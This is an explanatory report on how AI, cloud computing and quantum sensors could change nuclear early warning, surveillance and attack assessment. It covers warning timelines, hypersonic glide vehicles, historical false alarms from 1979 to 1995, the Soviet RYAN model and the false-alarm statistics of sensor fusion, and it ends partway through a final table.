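# How AI and quantum sensing could change early warning and surveillance in nuclear deterrence

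## What do early warning and surveillance do in nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making any attacker expect nuclear retaliation whose harm would outweigh the attack's gains. The threat is effective only if retaliation is still possible after the attack. A state that might lose all its weapons in the first half hour of a war can deter very little, however large its arsenal. Deterrence therefore depends on knowing whether an attack is under way and where the other side's weapons are. Satellites, radars, aircraft and underwater listening systems collect this information, and software sorts a growing share of it.

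*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), the classic statement of the problem, argued that deterrence required "a capability to strike second". A state's second-strike force is the weapons it expects to have left, and be able to use, after absorbing an attack. Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, was responding to the common belief that two nuclear-armed states deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the ten bombers were spread over ten bases, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater, a bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack directed at it.

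Wohlstetter listed six requirements for a retaliatory force. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive an enemy attack, receive an order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy its target despite shelters or evacuation. US planners still make a similar calculation. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of an official US Department of Defense handbook, calculates the probability that a weapon arrives by multiplying the probabilities that it works, survives until launch, and penetrates the defences. For example, if 100 warheads each had a 90% chance of working and a 90% chance of penetrating the defences (figures chosen only for illustration), about 81 would arrive if all survived until launch, but only about eight if the enemy destroyed 90 of them first.

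A counterforce strike is an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than on cities. The handbook lists missile silos, bomber and submarine bases, and command centres among the typical targets. A counterforce strike that leaves the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in return is a disarming first strike. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear state has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for more arms. It depends heavily on both sides believing that a disarming strike would fail.

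### How weapons survive

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 International Security policy brief, the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press name three methods: hardening, concealment and redundancy.

Hardening means putting the weapon inside something strong. A missile silo is a reinforced shaft that can withstand a nuclear explosion unless it is close. Attackers know where the silo is, so its safety depends on how accurately they can aim. Lieber and Press argue that modern accuracy has removed most of that safety.

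Other nuclear forces survive by being hard to find. A mobile launcher, the vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, has little protection against blast. But an attacker must know where it is when the warhead arrives, and a photograph of it becomes less useful as soon as it moves. Missile submarines, which are usually nuclear-powered (hence the naval abbreviation SSBN), rely on concealment the most. On patrol they stay submerged, out of reach of cameras and radar.

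Redundancy, meaning a large number of weapons, protects an arsenal because an attacker has to destroy nearly all of it. Even a strike that destroys 95 of 100 launchers leaves five nuclear missiles for retaliation. The United States also spreads its weapons among silos, submarines and bombers so that one technical surprise cannot expose them all. But arsenals have shrunk considerably since the Cold War, and if greater accuracy has also made hardening less effective, their survival depends more on concealment. A change in sensors therefore matters much more now than it would have in 1985.

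Instead of protecting a vulnerable missile, a state can fire it before the incoming warheads land. This is called launch on warning, and it depends entirely on early warning of the attack.

### What each kind of information is for

Strategic warning consists of signs that an adversary is preparing to attack within hours to weeks: launchers leaving their garrisons, unusual numbers of submarines putting to sea, bombers moving to secondary airfields. It informs decisions that leaders can mostly reverse, such as raising the alert level, dispersing forces or telephoning the other capital. Tactical warning is the detection of missiles or aircraft already on their way. There is at most half an hour before an intercontinental missile lands, so tactical warning informs quicker decisions, such as getting bombers off the ground, moving the leadership and calling the people who must confer.

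Attack assessment is the judgement of whether a detected attack is real, how large it is and what it is aimed at. Leaders use it to decide whether to retaliate, with what, and how soon. One missile heading for empty ocean and three hundred heading for silo fields both produce tactical warning, but they call for different responses.

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the continuous collection and analysis of information about an adversary's forces. It supplies most strategic warning and informs target lists, treaty monitoring and decisions about which weapons to buy. In daylight and clear weather, camera satellites collect much of this information. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) uses the radar's own motion to form detailed images of the ground by day or night and through cloud. Ground moving target indicator (GMTI) radar detects moving vehicles by the frequency shift of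 their echoes.

Definitions of warning vary. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, a paper from the US National Intelligence University, argues that American intelligence organisations have used the word "warning" inconsistently for decades. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, extend "strategic warning" to include the detection of launches. The narrower usage, which excludes launch detection, is worth keeping because a leader with three days' warning has more options than one with fifteen minutes.

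### The American warning chain

The US system is the best documented. It first detects a ballistic missile by the heat of its exhaust, which glows brightly in the short-wave infrared during the boost phase, while the engines burn. US warning satellites carry sensors for that part of the spectrum, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). Some are in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation, and others follow long elliptical orbits. They report a launch within minutes of liftoff, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026).

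Then the engines stop, the plume disappears, and the warheads coast through space for the middle part of the flight. Large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom detect and track them once they rise above the radar's horizon. Most of these radars cover the northern and ocean approaches. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the United States closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves a gap against missiles that take the longer southern route.

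The US Department of Defense divides the process into four steps. The first is surveillance, in which sensors detect and report an event. In the second, correlation, analysts and computers combine the reports with each other and with intelligence. In the third, warning, automated displays show the event, and staff check that the information is valid by talking to the sensor sites. In the last, assessment, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, judges how likely it is that North America is under attack, and the head of US Strategic Command validates missile warnings for other regions.

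The president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive the assessment in an emergency conference. Hays describes an escalating series of these conferences. Participants weigh the warning data in the first, deal with an attack that looks real in the next, and oversee the sending of orders in the last. Only the president can authorise a launch. During the Cold War, the United States also kept the organisation that assessed attacks separate from the one that would retaliate, partly to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

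Dual phenomenology is the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics must both confirm an attack. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects reflections of the radio waves it sends out, so a trick of the light that causes a false alarm on the satellite should not affect the radar. If each sensor gave a false alarm in one hour out of a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would give one in the same hour only once in a million hours. But a fault in a computer or data link that both sensors share can defeat the rule, and the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in computers, not in sensors. The official wording is also weaker than the rule as it is usually understood. The handbook says two independent sources "help clarify the operational situation", while Hays calls confirmation by both a requirement and adds that the term appears in no unclassified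 government document.

Hays sets out three options for a president facing a missile attack: launch once the warning is unambiguous, wait for the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack before choosing a reply. US policy deliberately leaves unclear which comes first. Launching on warning saves the silo missiles, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, so the assessment has to be right. A government confident that its submarines will survive can wait. If an adversary's surveillance undermined that confidence, the government would have more reason to fire early and would therefore depend more on accurate warning.

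### One network, two uses

Fetter and Sankaran list the jobs that satellites do for nuclear forces. Sensors that locate nuclear explosions help a government assess an enemy's attack and how well its own counterattack worked. Imaging, radar and eavesdropping satellites count an adversary's weapons both "for attack planning and to monitor compliance with arms control agreements". The same satellite picture of a missile garrison with three launchers missing can reassure a treaty inspector, alert a general to a coming attack, or start a search for the missing three.

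Warning and targeting also overlap on the ground. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle. In their example, a warning system detects a new launch, analysts work out where the missile is going, and targeting software reorders the list of targets for retaliation. Warning satellites are poor at finding a parked truck, though, because it has no rocket plume. The overlap is strongest where the data are combined. When one system holds launch detections, radar images and intercepted signals, a defender's picture is hard to distinguish from an attacker's.

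The owner of a new satellite constellation can sincerely describe it as a defence against surprise attack, while the country beneath it can just as reasonably see it as preparation for a disarming strike. Restraint would not easily resolve this disagreement, because militaries also want the same sensors for conventional wars. Lieber and Press expect the United States to keep improving these sensors whether or not it intends to threaten anyone's nuclear forces.

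Fetter and Sankaran expect better surveillance to make nuclear postures more predictable and worst-case guesses less likely. They also see a danger in it, even if it falls well short of continuous tracking. A country that can tell its rival is about to move launchers out of garrison may see a last chance to hit them before they leave.

### What AI, cloud computing and quantum sensors add

AI here mostly means machine learning, software that learns from examples to recognise a launcher in an image or a missile in a stream of radar returns. It helps by sorting data quickly. The American company Planet runs more than 150 small satellites that photograph the entire Earth every day at a resolution of 4 metres. For the land surface alone, that comes to roughly nine trillion pixels a day, far more than any staff of analysts could look at. Machine learning also increasingly performs sensor fusion,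 combining data from several sensors into one picture. Saltini and colleagues expect it to help separate warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command in 2025, wanted to use it to analyse large volumes of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data, with humans making the final decision on nuclear use.

Cloud computing pools storage and processors so that many users can reach them over a network. For surveillance, this lets an analyst or a program compare a new radar image with every earlier image of the same valley, and with photographs and radio intercepts from the same hour. Fetter and Sankaran note that the fastest computer of 1982 had 38 gigabytes of storage, while the fastest of 2022 had 750 petabytes, about 20 million times as much. The drawback is dependence on the network. Cortino and Murphy warn that the internet-like systems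 now entering US nuclear communications may be unproven under the conditions of an actual attack.

A quantum sensor measures magnetic fields, gravity, motion or time through the quantum states of atoms, electrons or light. Atoms of the same kind are identical, and a magnetic field shifts their energy levels by predictable amounts, which makes them very precise measuring instruments. In principle, such a sensor could detect the faint disturbance that a submarine's steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. Quantum sensors could also help the submarine navigate for longer without coming up for a satellite fix, so this technology, too, could help both the submarine and those searching for it. Fetter and Sankaran write that quantum technologies could "in theory" bring gains of "many orders of magnitude".

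### The two claims

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technological advances are undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals, so nuclear states can no longer take secure retaliation for granted. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2018) debated this argument in the same journal, in *Correspondence: New Era or New Error?*

The opposing claim is that the hider still has the advantage over the searcher. The hider can move, shut down its transmitters, build decoys and wait for cloud cover, and it succeeds if a handful of weapons escape. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. But they judge that even continuous satellite photography should pose no significant threat to nuclear forces, and they note that new technology also gives the hider better means of deception.

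The camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. The International Security brief concedes that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge" and that states can still protect their arsenals. It predicts a widening gap between the strongest powers, which will keep survivable forces, and countries with smaller arsenals, which will struggle to do so. If so, concealment could fail for North Korea while still working for the United States.

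## How much time does warning give leaders, and could AI or new satellites add to it?

A ballistic missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the northern United States. Leaders have less than half of that time to decide how to respond, because the rest is spent detecting the attack, confirming it and getting an order to the missile crews. The time limit matters most to a president who wants to launch the silo-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. Fetter and Sankaran give enough figures to reconstruct the timeline.

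### From launch to the last possible order

One example is a missile fired from the Russian base at Dombarovsky at the US missile base at Minot, North Dakota, about 8,500 km away. On a minimum-energy trajectory (the path that needs the least speed when the engines stop), the warhead would hit after about 31 minutes. The engines burn for the first three to five minutes, and infrared satellites detect the exhaust. At about minute 8, the warhead rises above the horizon of the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, now called Pituffik, and the radar confirms the attack. To be sure of launching every silo missile in time, the president must give the order by minute 22, nine minutes before impact. That leaves 14 minutes between radar confirmation and the deadline.

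Several steps have to fit into the last nine minutes. As Hays describes the process, the president proves their identity with codes from a card, and the Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into a short encrypted message, which goes out over several radio and satellite links at once. The launch crews check that the message is genuine, and no one can complete the procedure alone. The missiles then have to get clear before the incoming warheads arrive.

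Staff can call the first conference before minute 8, based on the satellite report, and Hays thinks a report from the main US warning satellites might be enough by itself to wake the president. A president who joined the call at minute 4 would have 18 minutes before the deadline, but would spend the first four without confirmation from a second kind of sensor.

Submarines can fire from much closer, so their missiles can arrive sooner. Fetter and Sankaran give 20 to 40 minutes for land-based and submarine missiles together, while Hays warns that a submarine attack might allow only minutes of warning. The standard equations for an unpowered warhead on a minimum-energy path give about 15 minutes for 3,000 km and about 12 for 2,000 km. The engine burn adds roughly two minutes, for totals of about 17 and 14. The same method reproduces the 31 minutes for 8,500 km. If the silo crews still needed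 nine minutes, the president would have to give the order within about eight minutes of a launch from 3,000 km, or about five minutes of a launch from 2,000 km, which is too little time for most of the conference procedure.

### What a glide vehicle does to the clock

A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a ballistic missile, re-enters the atmosphere soon after the engines stop, and glides to its target at an altitude of 40 to 50 km. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in 2019 that such a weapon might take half as long as a ballistic missile's 30 minutes, or less. Fetter and Sankaran find a much smaller difference. They calculate that a glider would take 28 minutes to travel 8,500 km, compared with 31 for a ballistic missile, and 19 minutes to travel 6,000 km, compared with 25. A ballistic warhead on a low, flat trajectory, which has been possible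 for sixty years, would arrive two to four minutes before the glider.

The glider's low path reduces the defender's warning time more than its speed does. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides distant objects at low altitude. The distance to the horizon is roughly √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and h is the object's altitude. A glider at 45 km comes over the horizon about 760 km away, a distance it covers in two and a half minutes at its average speed. A ballistic warhead at 1,000 km is above the horizon from more than 3,000 km away.

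On the Dombarovsky to Minot path, the Thule radar detects the glider nine minutes later than it would detect a ballistic warhead. The glider also lands three minutes sooner, so the president loses 12 minutes of radar warning. The table gives times in minutes after launch, except in the last row. The radar and deadline times were calculated by subtraction from Fetter and Sankaran's figures.

| Event | Ballistic warhead | Glide vehicle |
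|---|---|---|
| Engines stop | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Thule radar detects the weapon | 8 | 17 |
| Last moment for a launch order | 22 | 19 |
| Impact | 31 | 28 |
| Minutes left to decide after radar detection | 14 | 2 |

Two minutes is also the best case for the defender, because this path passes almost directly over the radar. On other paths, the glider would come into view later.

The loss matters less than the table suggests, because Russia or China would have to deploy hundreds of intercontinental gliders to threaten most of the 400 US missile silos. With fewer gliders, many of the missiles in those silos would survive even if the president missed the deadline.

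Gliders also make it harder to tell what an attacker is aiming at. Radar operators can usually predict a ballistic warhead's target 10 to 20 minutes before it lands, but a glider can change course on the way. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of a limited strike on an isolated factory that the defender mistakes for an attempt to kill its leaders. They add that this confusion is dangerous only if the defender fires before impact, and that leaders might decide to wait because of it.

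### Could satellites in low orbit give the time back?

Friction with the air makes a glider hot enough for infrared satellites to follow it. Fetter and Sankaran think existing sensors can do this, and satellites in low orbit should do it better because they are closer. A telescope collects about 1,300 times as much light from an object 1,000 km away as from the same object 36,000 km away, the height of geosynchronous orbit. But each low satellite covers a small area and soon moves on, so continuous coverage takes many of them.

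Large numbers of satellites are now affordable. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of reaching low orbit at about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on the Falcon Heavy rocket. Very small satellites with uncooled infrared cameras have already detected rocket plumes. A large constellation is also harder to destroy. Hyten, quoted by Hays, called the present generation of US warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets", and if an enemy disabled them, leaders would lose the first minutes of warning.

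If low-orbit satellites confirmed the glider's track by minute 8, when radar would have detected a ballistic warhead, the president would have 11 minutes to decide. That would recover nine of the 12 lost minutes. The other three would still be lost because the glider arrives sooner than the ballistic warhead.

Regaining those nine minutes means changing the rule of dual phenomenology, which requires both infrared satellites and radar to confirm an attack. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that the United States might instead accept two infrared detections, one of the rocket plume and one of the hot glider. The two signals look very different, and separate satellite systems could detect them. But the systems might still share software, data links or a weakness that a hacker could exploit.

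Even a small overlap in what causes false alarms would undo much of the protection from using two sensors. Two independent sensors that each give a false alarm in one hour out of a thousand would both give one in the same hour about once in 114 years. If a tenth of their false alarms came from a shared fault, this would happen about once in 14 months. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a government could sensibly let infrared tracking alone trigger steps it can reverse, such as getting bombers into the air, and still wait for radar before launching missiles.

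The United States is partway through building such a system. Two Pentagon bodies, the Missile Defense Agency and the Space Development Agency, launched missile-tracking satellites in February 2024. Hays, writing in January 2026, describes a wider effort, already well under way, that includes a new generation of infrared warning satellites and a "tracking layer" of many smaller ones. Unlike the older infrared satellites, the new networks lack certification for nuclear use, the formal process that shows a system will work as intended even under attack. The military is deploying distributed networks faster than it can settle how to certify them, and Hays asks how much weight a president should give to their lower-quality data.

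There is little public information about the condition of Russian and Chinese warning satellites in 2026. Vladimir Putin said in 2022 that Russia would launch hundreds of missiles on a signal from its warning system, but Fetter and Sankaran say it is unclear whether Russia also waits for radar. China is expanding its early warning as it moves towards launch on warning, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* argues that this gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process the data.

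### What AI could add after a launch

US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, first included a section on AI in nuclear command and control in its 2025 statement to Congress. As Saltini and colleagues summarise it, the command wants to use AI to collect and process data, share information quickly with allies, and support decisions. None of these tasks is specific to missile warning, but Saltini and colleagues infer from the statement and other official documents that warning systems will use AI to confirm threats sooner.

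Air Force and Space Force officials think AI could speed up decisions, transmit orders securely, process intelligence and manage maintenance, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. Chris McGuire, a former White House official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, expects AI to be "hugely beneficial" to early warning but thinks limits on AI should apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

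Once missiles are in the air, AI could shorten the work of matching a radar track to a satellite report, judging the size of the attack and preparing a summary for the president. It could not slow a warhead or make it rise above a radar's horizon sooner. The time for this work comes out of the timeline's 14 minutes for a ballistic attack or two minutes for a glider attack. If staff needed one minute to match the reports, the president would have one minute left to decide in a glider attack, and software that finished in a few seconds would nearly double that. In a ballistic attack, the same saving would turn 13 minutes into almost 14.

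### Warning before the launch

AI could add far more time before a launch than after one. An attack on a nuclear power would probably follow a crisis, and the attacker's forces would have to prepare for it. In the scenario Hays uses to test the US system, Russia puts its nuclear forces on higher alert and disperses its mobile missiles, while satellites pick up heat that might come from launch preparations. A government that recognised such a pattern two days ahead would have about 200 times the 14 minutes left after radar confirmation.

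Software can look for launch preparations by learning what normal activity at a base looks like and flagging departures from it. For example, launchers might leave their shelters, or fuel trucks might gather around a liquid-fueled missile. Unusual radio signals can also be a clue, and several small satellites can locate a transmitter by comparing the signals they receive. Exercises produce most of the same signs, so no single one is proof, and the software has to check many bases and many kinds of data every day.

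Fetter and Sankaran describe a series of US military experiments, led by the command responsible for defending North America, that tested AI tools on a wide range of indicators. One aim was to detect an invasion force gathering at a border. Another US military project trained algorithms to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary was preparing to launch a nuclear missile.

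Bad weather and darkness still leave gaps in what camera satellites can see. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather and daylight for 2021 at two US submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that camera satellites could have observed all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. To tell whether a whole force is moving, analysts therefore need radar or radio intercepts as well as photographs, and software to combine them.

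Early notice gives leaders time to ask the other government what it is doing, or to offer to pull back some of their own forces. They can also check whether the signs are real before anyone has to think about launching. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning and surveillance could greatly reduce the risk of unintended escalation if it gives leaders more time to decide.

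Leaders may also respond to warning by raising their own alert level, which the other side's sensors will detect. If both governments have good strategic warning, each may mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Better detection makes this mistake happen sooner unless someone explains the movements.

### The pre-emption window and "left of launch"

An attacker can use the same notice to time a strike before the missiles leave their garrisons. Fetter and Sankaran call this a perceived window of opportunity for a pre-emptive attack, meaning one launched to forestall an attack that the attacker believes is coming.

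How much time leaders have to act depends on how quickly the other side's preparations are noticed. Suppose a country's mobile launchers need two hours to scatter after the first visible preparations. If foreign analysts notice after 100 minutes, only 20 minutes remain, and a missile that takes 31 minutes to arrive can't hit the launchers before they scatter. If software flags the preparations after 10 minutes, 110 minutes remain. Subtracting the flight time and nine minutes to carry out the order leaves 70 minutes to decide whether to strike. Leaders could use the extra hour and a half for diplomacy, but it also makes an attack feasible.

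Chinese military researchers have a similar worry. In November 2026 The New York Times reported on more than 100 Chinese studies of AI and nuclear forces. It interviewed Gerald Brown, a former US State Department analyst, among others. According to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of the investigation, Brown said China fears that AI would let the United States strike quickly once any weapon left its hiding place or began to move.

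Military planners call stopping a missile before it leaves the ground "left of launch", because timelines are drawn from left to right. The methods include bombing the launcher, jamming its communications and sabotaging its control system by cyberattack. These operations and warning overlap closely. Fetter and Sankaran say the US project on North Korean launches is meant to anticipate launches and also to track and target the missiles in a crisis. A left-of-launch strike has to rely on strategic warning, because satellites detect a missile's plume only after launch. The attacker must therefore act on signs that might mean an exercise, and a mistaken strike would start the war it was meant to prevent.

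A government under surveillance can narrow the window by keeping some launchers in the field at all times, or by practising departures so often and so irregularly that an observer learns little from any one of them. But irregular practice also hides the signals that would have given diplomats their extra days. A window is tempting only to leaders who think war is imminent and believe that striking first would leave them better off than waiting.

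### Does AI shrink the time for a decision?

If AI processes warning data faster and the deadline stays at minute 22, leaders have more time to think. Hays argues that well-designed AI could also make the data clearer, which would allow longer conferences with more people. Many writers expect AI to speed up nuclear crises dangerously, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the risks that other studies raise. However, "speed" can refer either to how quickly a machine processes information or to how much pressure leaders are under to act, and an increase in the first does not have to increase the second.

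For the opposite view, people now most often quote a figure of 90 seconds, which comes from the same New York Times investigation, published on 23 November 2026. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less by building AI and other technologies into its decision systems. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the investigation the same day, and *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) quotes the researchers' sentence in French. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* presents the reduction as one of the researchers' scenarios, and the Taiwanese account calls it hypothetical.

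The figure is a Chinese estimate of what the American process might become, not a measurement of any existing system or an estimate of how long Chinese leaders would have. Some retellings omit these limits, including one in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, which presented the figure as the time available for decisions in nuclear crises generally. The starting figure is also somewhat doubtful, because Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes as the warning time for an intercontinental attack, and a president could not spend most of that time deliberating.

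If the 90-second figure is accurate, a faster decision would help a defender and an attacker in different ways. If the United States were under attack and needed only 90 seconds after radar confirmation, it would have more than 12 of its 14 minutes left, which it could use to check the data again. If it were hunting for Chinese missiles, it could strike sooner after finding one. With a 31-minute flight, cutting the decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds would reduce the total from 46–61 minutes to about 33. That would be a real gain for the attacker, though the missile's flight would still take up nearly all of the remaining time. The Chinese researchers' concern makes most sense as a fear of a faster first strike.

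That fear could shorten decisions in Beijing even without faster machines, because a government that doubts its missiles will survive has more reason to fire early. The 22-minute deadline in the American timeline arises from a similar concern and applies only if the president wants to launch the silo missiles before the warheads land. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, leaders may have minutes to decide on a launch on warning, but may have days or weeks in other situations.

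There is some evidence that organisations choose speed over caution. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that China's emphasis on rapid response may weaken checks against false alarms and unauthorised use. It cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, an emphasis American military analysts did not share. Chinese researchers do recognise the danger of false alarms, but the head of one office in the Rocket Force's equipment research academy more recently won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

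## Would AI make the assessment of an attack more or less reliable?

Extra minutes help a leader only if the warning is right. False alarms go back at least to 1960, when echoes from the Moon triggered a missile attack warning at an American radar in Greenland. Four later cases are better documented and show where errors get into the warning process and how people caught them.

### Four false alarms

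On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. The president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified papers, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches.

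Press reports blamed someone for loading an exercise tape by mistake, and many accounts still do. According to the Archive, however, test software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow got into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that raw satellite data exposed the error, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that the radars showed nothing either.

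A faulty chip worth less than 50 cents caused the false alarms of June 1980. A NORAD computer constantly sent messages to the other command posts, partly to check that the lines worked. The messages normally showed 000 missiles, but the chip turned some zeros into twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June. At 2:25 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. By 2:27 the command had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD gave the all-clear at 2:28 because none of its sensors had detected anything. Even so, Pentagon staff convened a conference at 2:39 and raised it to a more serious level at 2:49, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than a missile takes to fly from Russia to North Dakota.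 Three days later the same fault sent the bomber crews back to their aircraft.

The command posts had two displays, one with direct data from some of the satellites and radars and one with NORAD's processed summary. Podvig finds it telling that operators gave the summary so much weight when the direct data showed no attack.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite network falsely reported five American missiles, probably because sunlight was reflecting off high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, judged the alarm to be false. The Arms Control Association quotes his reason: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". His work also gave him grounds for doubt. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most working days adjusting the network's algorithms, and the military had put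 the network into service before it was fully ready. Physics Today reports that ground radar showed nothing unusual. Petrov judged well, but at least three more levels of command stood between his bunker and any decision to act.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a Black Brant XII rocket carrying instruments from an island off Norway to study the Northern Lights. Forden and colleagues show that it closely resembled an American Trident submarine missile. A burnt-out stage trailed behind it at about the right distance, and its nosecone came off at about the right height and speed. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from American silos would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded the Russian radars ahead of a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Satellites watching the American silos almost certainly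 showed no launches, and the Russians ended the alert after about ten minutes. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) is more sceptical, because officials in Moscow quickly recognised the mistake.

Petrov's rule of thumb would have been a poor guide in 1995, because the attack the Russians feared would have begun with a single missile. No kind of sensor deserves automatic trust either. According to a 2001 Cato Institute analysis, satellites reassured leaders in three of these four cases and caused the alarm in the other. In each case, the evidence that exposed the error had not passed through the part of the system that failed.

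### RYAN, an early computer model of the risk of war

The Soviet Union also tried to calculate how close war was. In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began an operation called RYAN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", to look for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise strike. Officers abroad had to report, for example, how many windows were lit at night in government buildings and whether blood banks were building up their stocks.

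A computer model supported the work. According to a 1990 study by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, the model held about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet analysts considered 60 percent safe and 40 percent critical. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45 percent.

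No attack was coming. RYAN's model measured relative strength, and the KGB had decided in advance that weakness meant danger. The human reporting was no better. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, later described colleagues who sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then counted the reports as evidence. Modern software could handle millions of items where RYAN handled thousands, but it would make the same kind of error if its designers based the indicators on a mistaken theory of how wars begin.

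### What is an alarm worth?

Even a very good sensor gives mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, a sensor detects 99% of attacks, and it gives one false alarm per thousand days. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Over a billion days, the sensor would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about a million false alarms, so about 0.1% of its alarms would be real.

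If a second sensor of the same quality were added, with errors independent of the first, and both had to agree, they would jointly detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, only about ten fewer than one sensor alone. Both would give a false alarm on only one day in a million, or about 1,000 days in all. An alarm from both would therefore mean an attack about 50% of the time, which is the statistical case for dual phenomenology.

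But if a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second sensor, the number of false alarms from both together rises from about 1,000 to about 101,000. Only about 1% of the alarms from both sensors would then be caused by an attack.

The assumed chance of attack matters just as much. In a severe crisis, a government might put it at one in a thousand per day. An alarm from the same pair of sensors, with a tenth of their false alarms shared, would then mean an attack about 91% of the time. Staff could reasonably rely on that figure if the crisis estimate were sound. If the estimate came from a model like RYAN's, they would be almost sure of an attack on the basis of a nearly worthless alarm. The danger is greatest when one program produces both the estimate and the alarm, because it could count the same misleading evidence twice.

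Warning staff had plenty of practice at dismissing signals. In 1979 and 1980, according to Podvig, physical events such as rocket launches led to 1,500 to 2,000 low-level conferences a year, and staff judged fewer than 100 a year to be a possible threat to North America. Computer and communication errors were much rarer. NORAD estimated that there were two or three a year, but it kept no record of them before June 1980.

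### One model for all the sensors

The main technical worry about AI in attack assessment is that sensor fusion, which Saltini and colleagues expect to reduce false alarms, could also make the satellite and radar detections depend on each other.

Engineers can fuse sensor data in two broad ways: they can use a separate program to classify each sensor's data and then compare the results, or they can feed all the raw data into a single model. The second method can be more sensitive, because a faint infrared trace and a faint radar echo may be convincing together even if neither is alone. But the model may have learned that a radar track usually follows a rocket plume, so a false plume in the satellite data could make it more likely to classify radar noise as a warhead. The radar would then appear to confirm the attack partly because of the satellite error. Separate programs can also share errors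 if their developers trained them on the same simulations.

The table extends the calculation to AI that removes 90% of each sensor's false alarms, which would be an impressive result, on the assumption that each sensor still detects 99% of attacks. Figures are per billion days, with an attack on one day in a million.

| Arrangement | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
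|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors | 980 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Two sensors, a tenth of false alarms shared | 980 | 101,000 | 1% |
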